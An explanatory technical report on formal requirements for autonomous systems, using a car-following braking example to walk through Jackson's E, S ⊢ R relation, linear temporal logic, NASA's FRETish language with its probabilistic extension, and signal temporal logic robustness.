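# Formal Requirements and Explicit Assumptions in the Engineering of Autonomous Systems

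## Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Autonomous systems are machines whose software makes decisions without a human in control, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and spacecraft that plan their own manoeuvres. Their builders have to write down what the machine must achieve before anyone can check whether it does. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with writing these requirements. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly how a system should behave and for proving, often with automatic tools, that a design behaves that way. A proof has to start from exact statements, but engineers mostly write requirements in English, and a single English sentence can mix what people want from the world, what the machine must do about it, and what everyone takes for granted.

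### A car that follows another car

An automated car follows another car along a road. A camera films the car ahead. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images, finds that car in each frame and estimates the distance to it. A controller, which is a hand-written program, uses the estimate to operate the brakes.

A *requirement* states what must be true in the world once the system operates, such as "The car never hits the car ahead." This example doesn't mention the camera or the software, and a bystander could judge whether it held.

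A *specification* states how the system itself must behave, in terms of what it can sense and control. An example is "The controller applies full braking whenever the measured gap falls below 20 m." This specification must refer to the measured gap because the controller has no access to the true one.

Three *assumptions* connect the measured gap to a collision. An assumption is a statement about the world or another component that the engineers take as true and the system cannot enforce. The assumptions here are that the measured gap is off by at most 2 m, that the road has enough grip for the automated car to brake at 5 m/s² (losing 5 metres per second of speed every second), and that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

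Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how such statements fit together in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Their word for the part of the world that the machine will act on is the environment, and Zave sums up the paper by calling the environment the only thing that matters when it comes to requirements. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation in one line:

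$$E, S \vdash R$$

$E$ stands for the assumptions about the environment, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. The sign $\vdash$ means that the right side can be deduced from the left. Jackson distinguishes the three by grammatical mood. $R$ and $S$ express wishes, which the machine has to make true, and $E$ expresses facts, which hold whatever the machine does. These facts have to describe the world as it will be with the machine running in it. Jackson gives traffic patterns as an example of something notoriously hard to predict in this way, which is a problem for anyone building a car.

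### Does the requirement follow?

A car braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car ahead, braking at 8 m/s², stops after 25 m. The automated car, braking at 5 m/s², needs 40 m, so the gap shrinks by 15 m. If the measured gap is 20 m when the car ahead starts to brake, the true gap is at least 18 m. At least 3 m therefore remain when both cars have stopped, so the requirement holds.

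However, it also depends on facts that are not on the list. Both cars must be travelling at 20 m/s, the reading must be exactly 20 m when the car ahead starts to brake, the detector's error must stay the same over the next few seconds, and the brakes must take effect at once. If the automated car instead approaches a car stopped at a red light, it still needs 40 m to stop but starts braking at most 22 m away. The specification as written then produces a crash, even though all three assumptions are true. The engineers can raise the set distance above 42 m. They can also add an assumption that rules the situation out, but that would be hard to defend on a road with traffic lights.

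For this reason, Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment rather than an implication. Entailment requires $R$ to follow from the written statements $E$ and $S$ with no further knowledge of the environment. The implication "if $E$ and $S$, then $R$" might happen to be true on the roads where the car drives, which would make it another unwritten fact about the world.

Van Lamsweerde calls deductions of this kind "satisfaction arguments" in *From Worlds to Machines* and adds that the statements on the left must be consistent with one another. In logic a contradiction entails everything, so two contradictory assumptions would "prove" that the car never hits anything.

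### When an assumption is false

Keep the extra conditions (equal speeds, a reading of 20 m, a steady error, instant brakes) and let one of the three listed assumptions fail at a time:

| Situation | True gap when braking starts | Car ahead stops after | Automated car needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, worst case | 18 m | 25 m | 40 m | 3 m to spare |
| The detector reads 6 m too long | 14 m | 25 m | 40 m | crash, 1 m short |
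| A wet patch limits the automated car to 4 m/s² | 18 m | 25 m | 50 m | crash, 7 m short |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 18 m | 20 m | 40 m | crash, 2 m short |

In each of these crashes, the controller braked the moment the reading dropped below 20 m. It met its specification, so no test against that specification would find a fault.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) analyses a similar, well-known case from aviation. An aircraft's reverse thrust was required to be available only while the aircraft was moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enabled reverse thrust if and only if pulses arrived from sensors on the wheels. This relied on two assumptions, that pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt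 touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire, killing two people. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, and van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident might have resulted from the second assumption, which is false when a plane aquaplanes.

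Some entries in $E$ are more certain than others. Van Lamsweerde separates domain properties, which hold by natural law (the braking formula above), from domain hypotheses, which describe the world but could be false (the grip of the road, the limit on how hard other cars brake). Expectations, a third kind, prescribe behaviour to people or devices that the machine cannot control, such as "the owner keeps the camera lens clean". These distinctions matter in practice because a law of physics needs no monitoring, whereas an expectation may call for a written procedure or a warning light so that people do what the argument relies on.

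This vocabulary is not universal in engineering documents. Easterbrook points out that many authors do not distinguish requirements from specifications, and neither does the IEEE's 1998 standard on the subject. A document with "requirements" in its title may therefore contain only statements about software signals, leaving $R$ and $E$ unwritten.

### Runs, safety and liveness

Reasoning about such statements mathematically requires a way to describe behaviour over time. A *state* is a snapshot of everything the description tracks at one moment, in this example the two speeds, the true gap, the measured gap and whether the brakes are on. A *proposition* is a statement that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the measured gap is below 20 m". A *run* is the sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through. A requirement divides all conceivable runs into acceptable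 and unacceptable ones.

Choosing the propositions requires more judgment than it seems to. Jackson remarks that a traffic incident can leave people in doubt over whether the cars hit each other, whereas nobody doubts whether a typist hit a given key, because engineers designed the keyboard to make this unambiguous. The running example needs a similarly clear definition, for instance that a hit is any state in which the true gap is zero. This definition includes a gentle touch of bumpers at walking pace but excludes a stone that flies off one car into the other.

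*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) defines two very common kinds of property in the usual way. *Safety* means that something bad never happens, and *liveness* means that something good will eventually happen. For example, "The car never hits the car ahead" is a safety property, and "After it has stopped, the car eventually drives on" is a liveness property. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about a system's runs, has operators for both.

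More precisely, safety and liveness properties differ in whether a finite recording of a run can prove a violation. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment proves the violation, whatever happens next. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because a stopped car might still drive on after the recording ends. Under this distinction, "the car drives on within 30 seconds" is a safety property, since 30 seconds of standing still refute it. Usage varies, however. Jackson holds that any specification must reduce to commands that either bring about an event within a set time of some condition or block an event while some condition lasts, and classes the commands with a deadline as liveness.

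Safety alone is easy to achieve. A car that never leaves the garage never hits the car ahead, so the specification also needs a statement with an "eventually" or a deadline to exclude that solution.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that a system satisfies a statement of what it should do. *Validation* checks that the statement is the right one, which for a formal statement includes checking that it expresses what people intended. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

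Easterbrook uses $E$, $S$ and $R$ to define verification and validation more exactly, dividing each into two checks. Verification checks whether the program satisfies $S$, and whether $S$ together with $E$ yields $R$. Validation checks whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood all the relevant facts about the environment. If the statements are precise enough, both verification checks are objective, and a computer could in principle carry them out. Validation remains a matter of judgement, because two competent people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the customer wants.

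The crashes above differ in this respect. At the red light, $R$ did not follow from $E$ and $S$, and a careful verifier would have found the error with pencil and paper. On the wet patch, the deduction was valid but one of its premises was false. Finding that error required knowledge of roads, which no proof could have supplied.

### What autonomy changes

The same logic applies to autonomous systems as to thrust reversers and lifts, but autonomy makes $E$ longer and harder to trust. A car on a public road operates in an open environment, meaning that nobody can list everything that may appear in it. Luckcuck considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems. These systems also have no operator to compensate for missing rules. A human driver keeps a greater distance on a wet road without being given a rule, but an autonomous car does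 so only if engineers write one.

The detector is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The 2 m bound on its error comes from tests on a collection of images, not from its code, and holds on the road only as far as the road resembles those images. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, looked for conditions under which such assumptions fail. They ran an automated braking system with a trained pedestrian detector in a driving simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in cases that involved small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They attributed failures in extreme fog to assumptions about the environment that nobody had bounded properly. They argue that for such systems the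 relation between $E$, $S$ and $R$ becomes conditional and keeps evolving, as each failure leads the engineers to change one of the three.

Whether the 2 m is an assumption depends on which component an engineer is building. Jackson treats the border between machine and environment as relative. For the programmers of an operating-system kernel, for example, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. Similarly, the detector is part of the environment for the people who write the controller, so they assume the 2 m. The people who train the detector have to deliver it, and a contract between the two components would record it as a requirement on the detector.

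In *Specification*, the paper of an invited talk from July 2016, Rozier calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in the verification and validation of autonomous systems. Her main figures come from studies of automated air traffic control that used model checking, an automatic and exhaustive search of a system model for runs that break a property. In one study, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer ran for less than 10 hours. In a follow-on study with many candidate designs, preparing the inputs took over 1000 person-hours, and the 1620 checks took about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computing.

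These numbers are good evidence that the human part dominates, but weaker evidence for the exact claim, because the hours cover both the formulas that express the requirements and the model of how the system works. Rozier expects that synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its formulas, will eventually ease the modelling work and leave the formulas as the part that no tool supplies. The figures also predate language models that can draft either input. Her observations from NASA may be stronger evidence. Some critical systems there went through design without anything a formal-methods specialist would recognise as a set of requirements. Other projects defined their requirements only at the testing phase, and still others wrote requirements that mixed the system's structure, its intended behaviour and legal justification, sometimes in one sentence.

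In a June 2026 report based on a workshop held two years earlier with 30 participants, Farrell and colleagues name the modelling of open, unpredictable environments as a central challenge for verification and validation, and do not rank specification first. In Jackson's notation, this is a problem with $E$ more than with $S$. Their disagreement with Rozier is probably smaller than it sounds, because a specification that relies on unexamined assumptions is incomplete, and the same people usually have to write both the specification and the assumptions. The workshop's participants found it hard even to define properties such as "avoid collisions with pedestrians" for systems that learn. They ask for an "overarching specification style" built on pairs of assumptions and guarantees, and for new languages that can express what it means for a perception component to be correct. Their roadmap places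 specification languages for component contracts ten to twenty years away.

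## From English sentences to temporal logic

Temporal logic replaces English words for time with a few operators, each defined exactly as a condition on runs. The most common kind, linear temporal logic (LTL), numbers the states of a run as steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. A formula is true or false at a given step, depending on what happens at that step and afterwards.

### The operators

Let $p$ and $q$ be propositions. At step $i$,

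- $X\,p$ ("next") is true if $p$ holds at step $i+1$;
- $F\,p$ ("eventually") is true if $p$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step;
- $G\,p$ ("always"; the letter stands for "globally") is true if $p$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step;
- $p\,U\,q$ ("until") is true if $q$ holds at some step $j \ge i$ and $p$ holds at every step from $i$ to $j-1$.

Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. At step $i$, $F_{\le n}\,p$ is true if $p$ holds at one or more steps from $i$ to $i+n$, and $G_{\le n}\,p$ is true if $p$ holds at all of them. The formula $p\,U_{\le n}\,q$ is the same as $p\,U\,q$ except that $q$ must hold at some step from $i$ to $i+n$.

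In the following runs of the automated car, each step lasts half a second. B marks a step in which the car brakes, S one in which it stands still, and a dash one in which it does neither. The last symbol repeats forever, and each formula is evaluated at the first step.

| Formula | True on | False on |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,\textit{braking}$ | – B – – | B – – – |
| $F\,\textit{braking}$ | – – – B | – – – – |
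| $G\,\textit{braking}$ | B B B B | B B B – |
| $\textit{braking}\;U\;\textit{standstill}$ | B B B S | B B – S |
| $F_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking}$ | – – B – | – – – B |
| $G_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking}$ | B B B – | B B – B |
| $\textit{braking}\;U_{\le 2}\;\textit{standstill}$ | B B S S | B B B S |

The "until" formula is also false on a run where the car brakes forever without coming to a standstill, because "until" requires $q$ to be true at some point.

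Operators can nest, and their order matters. $G\,F\,p$ means that $p$ holds infinitely often, whereas $F\,G\,p$ means that from some step on, $p$ holds at every step.

### Restricted English

Few engineers write such formulas by hand, and ordinary English leaves out information that a formula needs. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* takes an example from a public set of challenge problems by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, in which an autopilot has to change from one state to another when the pilot is in control. The requirement could apply at every moment when the pilot is in control, or only at the moment when the pilot takes over. It could also require the change to happen instantly or within some time limit. Restricted English is a compromise that keeps sentences readable but allows few enough forms that each can have a single meaning.

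The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a light version of this idea. Rolls-Royce and many other organisations use it, according to Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues (2017), in *Just Formal Enough*. Glinz, in *Requirements Engineering I*, illustrates its five templates with aircraft, and they carry over easily to the car:

- no keyword, for something that applies without restriction: "The controller shall log every use of the brakes."
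- "when", for an event: "When the gap becomes unsafe, the controller shall apply the brakes."
- "while", for a state: "While the car is moving, the controller shall keep the doors locked."
- "if … then", for unwanted behaviour: "If the camera fails, then the controller shall stop the car."
- "where", for an optional feature: "Where the car has a rain sensor, the controller shall lengthen the gap in rain."

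EARS separates events from states, which answers the first question about the autopilot, but it has no slot for a deadline, so the second remains unanswered. The templates are informal, so Lúcio and colleagues had to build a separate tool, EARS-CTRL, to analyse EARS requirements automatically.

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, started from the logical end in 1999. Their pattern system came out of an examination of over 500 temporal specifications, according to the slides *Specification Checking*. Each pattern describes a kind of behaviour, such as absence (something never happens) or response (one thing follows another), and goes with a scope, the part of the run in which it has to hold. For example, "between the start of braking and standstill, the car never accelerates" is absence with a "between" scope. *Property Specification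 Pattern Notes* gives the formula:

$$G\big((Q \wedge F\,R) \to (\neg P\;U\;R)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the start of braking, $R$ is standstill, $P$ is accelerating, $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not" and $\to$ means "if … then". The part $F\,R$ is easy to forget. Without it, the formula would also require every braking manoeuvre to end in a standstill, because "until" is false if $R$ never becomes true. Writers who take the pattern from a catalogue don't have to remember this part, because the pattern already includes it. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, later extended the patterns with events, meaning changes in a variable's value. Events matter for one of FRETish's main distinctions, described below.

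### The fields of FRETish

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) borrows from both EARS and the patterns. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes the first release, in which users type a sentence in a restricted English called FRETish and the tool returns a temporal formula, an explanation in words, a diagram and a simulator for trying out example runs. NASA's *FRET* is open source and has reached version 3.0. More recently, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have used language models to turn free English into structured English as an intermediate step towards logic.

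A FRETish sentence has up to seven fields, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) gives their current order:

| Field | Example | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| scope | in following mode | no |
| condition | whenever gap_unsafe | no |
| component | the car | yes |
| shall | shall | yes |
| probability | with probability > 0.99 | no |
| timing | within 1 second | no |
| response | satisfy braking | yes |

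The response is a proposition, such as "braking" or "speed < 20 & !accelerating". The component and the word "shall" record who has the obligation but don't affect the formula. The other fields determine the formula's shape.

*Timing* has ten options. The table gives the formula for each, evaluated at the step where the requirement takes effect; $r$ is the response and $s$ is a stop condition. The translations follow *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025).

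| Timing | Formula |
|---|---|
| immediately | $r$ |
| at the next timepoint | $X\,r$ |
| always | $G\,r$ |
| never | $G\,\neg r$ |
| eventually | $F\,r$ |
| within $n$ steps | $F_{\le n}\,r$ |
| for $n$ steps | $G_{\le n}\,r$ |
| after $n$ steps | $G_{\le n}\,\neg r \,\wedge\, F_{\le n+1}\,r$ |
| until $s$ | $(r\;U\;s) \,\vee\, G\,r$ |
| before $s$ | $(\neg s\;U\;(r \wedge \neg s)) \,\vee\, G\,\neg s$ |

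The sign $\vee$ means "or". FRETish "until" is weaker than the operator $U$, because the stop condition may never occur as long as the response continues. Similarly, "before driving_off the doors are closed" holds for a car that never drives off, whether or not its doors ever close. "For 2 steps" covers three states, the present one and the next two.

*Scope* has eight options: the whole run (if the field is empty), in a mode, not in it, before it, after it, and three that begin with "only". *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines a scope as picking out intervals of the run, and the rest of the sentence has to hold in each one. For example, "In following mode the car shall always satisfy brakes_ready" becomes $G(\textit{following} \to \textit{brakes\_ready})$.

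Less obviously, a requirement holds by default if its scope interval ends before the deadline. A car that leaves following mode half a second after the gap becomes unsafe therefore satisfies "in following mode … within 1 second" without braking. "Only" scopes can mislead too. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) gives the example "Only in landing mode shall the system eventually satisfy landing_gear_down", which forbids lowering the gear in any other mode but doesn't require lowering it for landing.

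*Condition* has two forms apart from an empty field. "Upon $c$" takes effect at each step where $c$ becomes true, and also at the start of the scope if $c$ already holds there. "Whenever $c$" takes effect at every step where $c$ is true. If $\varphi$ is the formula for the timing and response, the two translations over a whole run are:

$$\text{whenever: } G(c \to \varphi) \qquad\quad \text{upon: } (c \to \varphi) \wedge G\big((\neg c \wedge X\,c) \to X\,\varphi\big)$$

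In FRET, "when", "if" and "where" all mean "upon". Papers on FRET also call an "upon" condition a "regular" condition or a "trigger", and a "whenever" condition a "holding" or "continual" condition.

### Translating one requirement

Take the sentence "whenever gap_unsafe the car shall within 1 second satisfy braking". The engineers first have to decide what gap_unsafe stands for. The earlier calculation used a measured gap of 20 m and assumed that the brakes take effect at once. At 20 m/s, a delay of one second adds 20 m to the distance that the car needs, so the threshold has to rise to 40 m to keep the same 3 m to spare. With gap_unsafe meaning "the measured gap is below 40 m", the translation goes as follows:

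1. FRET recognises the combination of fields, here an empty scope, a "whenever" condition, no probability and "within" timing.
2. The timing and response give $F_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking}$, because one second is two steps of half a second.
3. The condition wraps this in $G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to \ldots)$.
4. The scope is empty, so the formula applies to the whole run and needs no further change.

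$$G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking})$$

If the requirement began with "in following mode", the last step would add conditions for the points where the mode begins and ends. A comparable requirement by Mavridou and colleagues, about an aircraft in auto-takeoff mode, takes one line in FRETish and several lines of nested brackets in temporal logic.

The conversion from seconds to steps should be checked separately. In the worked example by Conrad and colleagues, "within 3 seconds" becomes a bound of 3 steps, which is correct only if each step lasts one second.

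### Small words with large effects

Suppose the gap stays unsafe for two seconds and the car only dabs its brakes:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap_unsafe | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| braking | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

With "upon", the requirement takes effect only at step 1. The car brakes at step 3, one second later, so the run is acceptable. With "whenever", the requirement also takes effect at step 4, where the gap is still unsafe. The car does not brake again by step 6, so the run violates the requirement. "Whenever" is the better choice here, although it still allows the car to brake in only one step out of three. To keep the brakes on while the gap is unsafe, the writer could use "whenever gap_unsafe the car shall immediately satisfy braking".

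"Immediately" means in the same step of the run, which can still involve a physical delay. Time in FRETish is discrete, so the formula doesn't describe what happens within a step. If each step lasts half a second, the car could travel almost 10 m between the unsafe reading and the start of braking and still count as braking immediately. Someone has to choose the length of a step and justify it separately.

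Pressburger's tutorial shows a different problem with the sentence "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". "Always" here means from then on, so the autopilot would have to hold its altitude even after the pilot switched altitude hold off. The fix is to move the condition into the response: "shall always satisfy if altitude_hold_selected then maintain_altitude". The same mistake in the running example would make the car keep braking forever after its first unsafe gap.

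The easiest mistake is to leave out the timing, because FRET interprets a requirement without timing as "eventually". "Whenever gap_unsafe the car shall satisfy braking" becomes $G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F\,\textit{braking})$, which a car satisfies even if it doesn't brake until an hour after a collision. With "within 1 second", the requirement is a safety property. Without it, the requirement is a liveness property, and no finite recording can show that the car violated it.

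Experienced users write such sentences. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) includes a requirement, with no timing, that an aircraft engine's controller satisfy its control objectives under sensor faults. Across the paper's four case studies, 66 of the 211 requirements in FRETish had either "eventually" or an empty timing field. The count doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear how many of these timing choices were deliberate.

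### Checking that the formulas match the English

People who use FRET because they can't read temporal logic are unlikely to notice a wrong formula. FRET's developers therefore first tested the formulas automatically. A program generates example runs, uses the intended meaning of each sentence to determine whether a run should satisfy it, and compares the answer with a model checker's result for the formula.

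Conrad and colleagues went further and proved the match for every finite run, using PVS, a theorem prover that checks each proof step mechanically. They first defined the meaning of FRETish without temporal logic: a scope yields a list of intervals, a condition yields the trigger points in each interval, and the timing determines where the response must hold relative to those points. For "within $d$", if a trigger occurs at step $t$ and its deadline $t+d$ lies inside the interval, the response must hold at some step from $t$ to $t+d$. The main theorem is that a run satisfies a requirement under this definition if and only if FRET's formula is true on that run.

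At the time, FRETish had 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing. Conrad and colleagues proved the timing options correct for an arbitrary interval and then handled the scopes, rather than proving each combination separately. A new timing option would therefore need only one new lemma. They found two mistakes in the published description of the translation, though the program itself was correct in both cases. One mistake concerned "eventually" after a mode that never occurs, and the other concerned a mode that already holds at the first step of a run.

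The theorem covers formulas in past-time logic, whose operators ("previous", "once", "historically", "since") refer back from the latest state. These suit a monitor on board a vehicle, which can observe only the run so far. FRET's makers tested the future-time formulas used above but had no such proof for them, and "whenever" and probabilities were added later. The proof also depends on the definition of FRETish. Conrad and colleagues tested their definition against the tool's older one on 10,000 cases, but no theorem can establish that an engineer who types "if … always" means "from then on".

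### Adding probabilities

A car with an imperfect detector may be unable to brake in time on every run, so an engineer may want to require that it does so with a high probability. In December 2025, Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish with a field for this. The formulas are in PCTL\*, a probabilistic temporal logic with an operator $P$. $P_{>0.99}[\varphi]$ is true in a state if the system's behaviour from there on satisfies $\varphi$ with a probability above 0.99. Evaluating it requires a model that assigns probabilities to the system's steps. With "with probability > 0.99" added, the running example becomes:

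$$P_{\ge 1}\big[\,G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to P_{>0.99}[\,F_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking}\,])\,\big]$$

Mavridou and colleagues put the field before the timing, so that it limits how often the car may miss the deadline once the gap is unsafe. If the field came at the very beginning of the sentence, the bound would apply to the whole conditional. A car with no brakes would then meet the requirement with probability 0.999 if the gap became unsafe on only one run in a thousand. If the field came directly before the response, the bound would apply to a true-or-false statement about a state, whose probability is always 0 or 1.

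Together with "whenever", the new field raised the number of combinations from 160 to 560. The accompanying proof shows that the translation always ends and produces a grammatical formula, which is much less than the 2022 theorem proved. To check that the formulas had the intended meaning, Mavridou and colleagues relied on tests with over 7000 randomly generated models. The tests revealed a subtle error in an early version, which enforced a requirement "in" a mode only if the mode came to an end, so a car that stayed in following mode for ever would have been exempt.

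To find out how much the language covers, they tried to express 391 existing requirements:

| Source of the requirements | Total | Expressed |
|---|---|---|
| A 2008 survey of industrial requirements | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark of probabilistic models | 38 | 30 |
| An aircraft perception system by the company RTX | 21 | 21 |
| All | 391 | 334 (85%) |

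The 85% is a share of only the requirements that fit PCTL\*, because Mavridou and colleagues excluded properties that need other logics, such as those about long-run behaviour or accumulated costs. Many of the remaining requirements were also simple, since five combinations of fields account for 69.8% of the 334. The RTX set is smaller but closer to the systems this report covers, and confirming that its 21 formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. The numbers in requirements need checking as well as the wording. The English version of one RTX requirement has "greater than 0.99%", a bound of less than one in a hundred, where the FRETish version has "> 0.9999".

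### What FRETish cannot express

Of the 57 requirements that failed, 49 did so because of limits that FRETish had before the extension. FRETish has no time windows that start later than the present, so it cannot express a bound on the probability that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. It also lacks nested temporal operators and the bounded "until". A writer can work around the missing bounded "until" in a requirement without probabilities by splitting "brake until the gap is safe, which must happen within 5 seconds" into one sentence with "until" and another with "within". This doesn't work for probabilistic requirements, because two events that each have a probability above 0.99 may have a joint probability barely above 0.98. The other eight requirements nested one probability inside another in ways that the extension doesn't support.

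Farrell and colleagues needed quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"), which FRETish lacks. For an engine with many sensors, they had to use a naming convention to cover all of them. For a rover, they added auxiliary variables to seven requirements and put the quantifiers in by hand later. The same problem arises when a car must "keep a safe distance from every vehicle in view", since the number of vehicles keeps changing. Farrell and colleagues also found mode changes awkward to express. "In following mode" is a natural scope, but FRETish has no built-in way to make a switch to another mode the response, so the writer needs a separate variable to track the mode.

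Other gaps come from the logic itself. An LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. Mavridou's slides list the requirement that a neural network be robust to small changes in an image, which LTL can't express because it involves comparing the network's outputs on two different images. The propositions are also either true or false, so measured gaps of 39.9 m and 5 m are equally unsafe in every formula above. Distinguishing them requires a logic over measured signals.

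## What makes a requirement testable

A requirement is *testable* if some procedure can check whether a run, recorded or live, satisfies it. The procedure can use only measured quantities. "The car never hits the car ahead" is easy to test in a simulator, because the simulator computes the true positions of both cars. On the road, the test has to use the measured gap or a second, more accurate sensor.

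Some requirements cannot be tested because they concern reasoning that an observer cannot measure. For example, Rule 163 of the Highway Code, the UK's rulebook for road users, says that drivers should not assume they can follow a vehicle ahead that is overtaking. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned clauses of the Highway Code into automatic pass-or-fail checks but left out clauses of this kind. An observer can see whether an automated car followed the other vehicle, but not what it assumed, because there is no standard way for the car to report its reasoning.

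### What a finite recording can settle

Every recording ends, which limits the verdicts it can support:

| Requirement | Can a recording refute it? | Can a recording confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gap never falls below 40 m | yes | no |
| The car eventually brakes | no | yes |
| Whenever the gap is below 40 m, the car eventually brakes | no | no |
| Whenever the gap is below 40 m, the car brakes within 1 second | yes | no |
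| During the first 60 seconds, whenever the gap is below 40 m, the car brakes within 1 second | yes | yes |

The first two requirements are the familiar cases of safety and liveness. The third is the worst case because no finite observation can confirm or refute it. If the car has not braked for an unsafe gap, it may still do so later, and if it has braked every time, another unsafe gap may follow. FRET produces this kind of requirement when the writer forgets the timing. Adding a deadline makes the requirement refutable. Limiting the whole requirement to 60 seconds makes it confirmable as well, after 61 seconds at the latest. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) considers such a limit acceptable in practice if it is long enough for the real task, for example if it covers an aircraft's flight time.

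Another option is to treat the end of the recording as the end of time. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues do this in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, where they check German motorway rules against recorded traffic. This method always gives a verdict, but the verdict can depend on when somebody stopped the recording. For example, "After it has stopped, the car eventually drives on" is false of any recording that ends while the car is waiting at a red light.

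### Measuring the distance to a violation

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, can express how far a gap is from the threshold. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured signals, such as "gap ≥ 40". Its operators include time intervals, such as $G_{[0,20]}$, which means "at every moment from now until 20 seconds from now".

An STL formula is true or false of a run, but it also has a *robustness value*, written $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the number is the margin. The following are the standard rules, as Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give them, with "or" added:

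| Formula | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x \ge c$ | $x(t) - c$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
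| $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | the maximum, for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, of $\min\big(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,t']}\rho(\varphi,t'')\big)$ |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because one failure is enough to break them. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. (In continuous time, the infimum and supremum replace the minimum and maximum.)

One example is the requirement "the gap is always at least 40 m", where the 40 m comes from assumptions about speed and braking. If the detector measures gaps of 45, 42 and 41 m, the margins are 5, 2 and 1 m, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, 1 m. If the next reading is 37 m, its margin is −3 m and the robustness value drops to −3 m. Later readings can lower the value further but cannot raise it.

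The margin is in metres, so it can be compared directly with the detector's error. If the detector may be off by 2 m, the margin must be at least 2 m to show that the true gap never fell below 40 m, so a margin of 1 m isn't enough. However, the margin depends only on the smallest gap measured, so a car that dips to 37 m for one reading gets the same −3 m as a car that stays at 37 m for an hour.

### A response with a deadline

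A response requirement combines several of these rules. Suppose that whenever the gap is below 40 m, the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder within one second. To keep the example short, the requirement covers only gaps in the first 1.5 seconds:

$$G_{[0,1.5]}\big(\textit{gap} < 40 \;\to\; F_{[0,1]}\,(\textit{braking} \ge 3)\big)$$

"If $p$ then $q$" is the same as "not $p$, or $q$", so the value at each moment is the larger of the margin by which the gap is safe and the margin by which the hardest braking in the next second exceeds 3 m/s².

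| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 42 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
| Braking (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap minus 40 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | | |
| Hardest braking in the next second, minus 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Larger of the two | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | |

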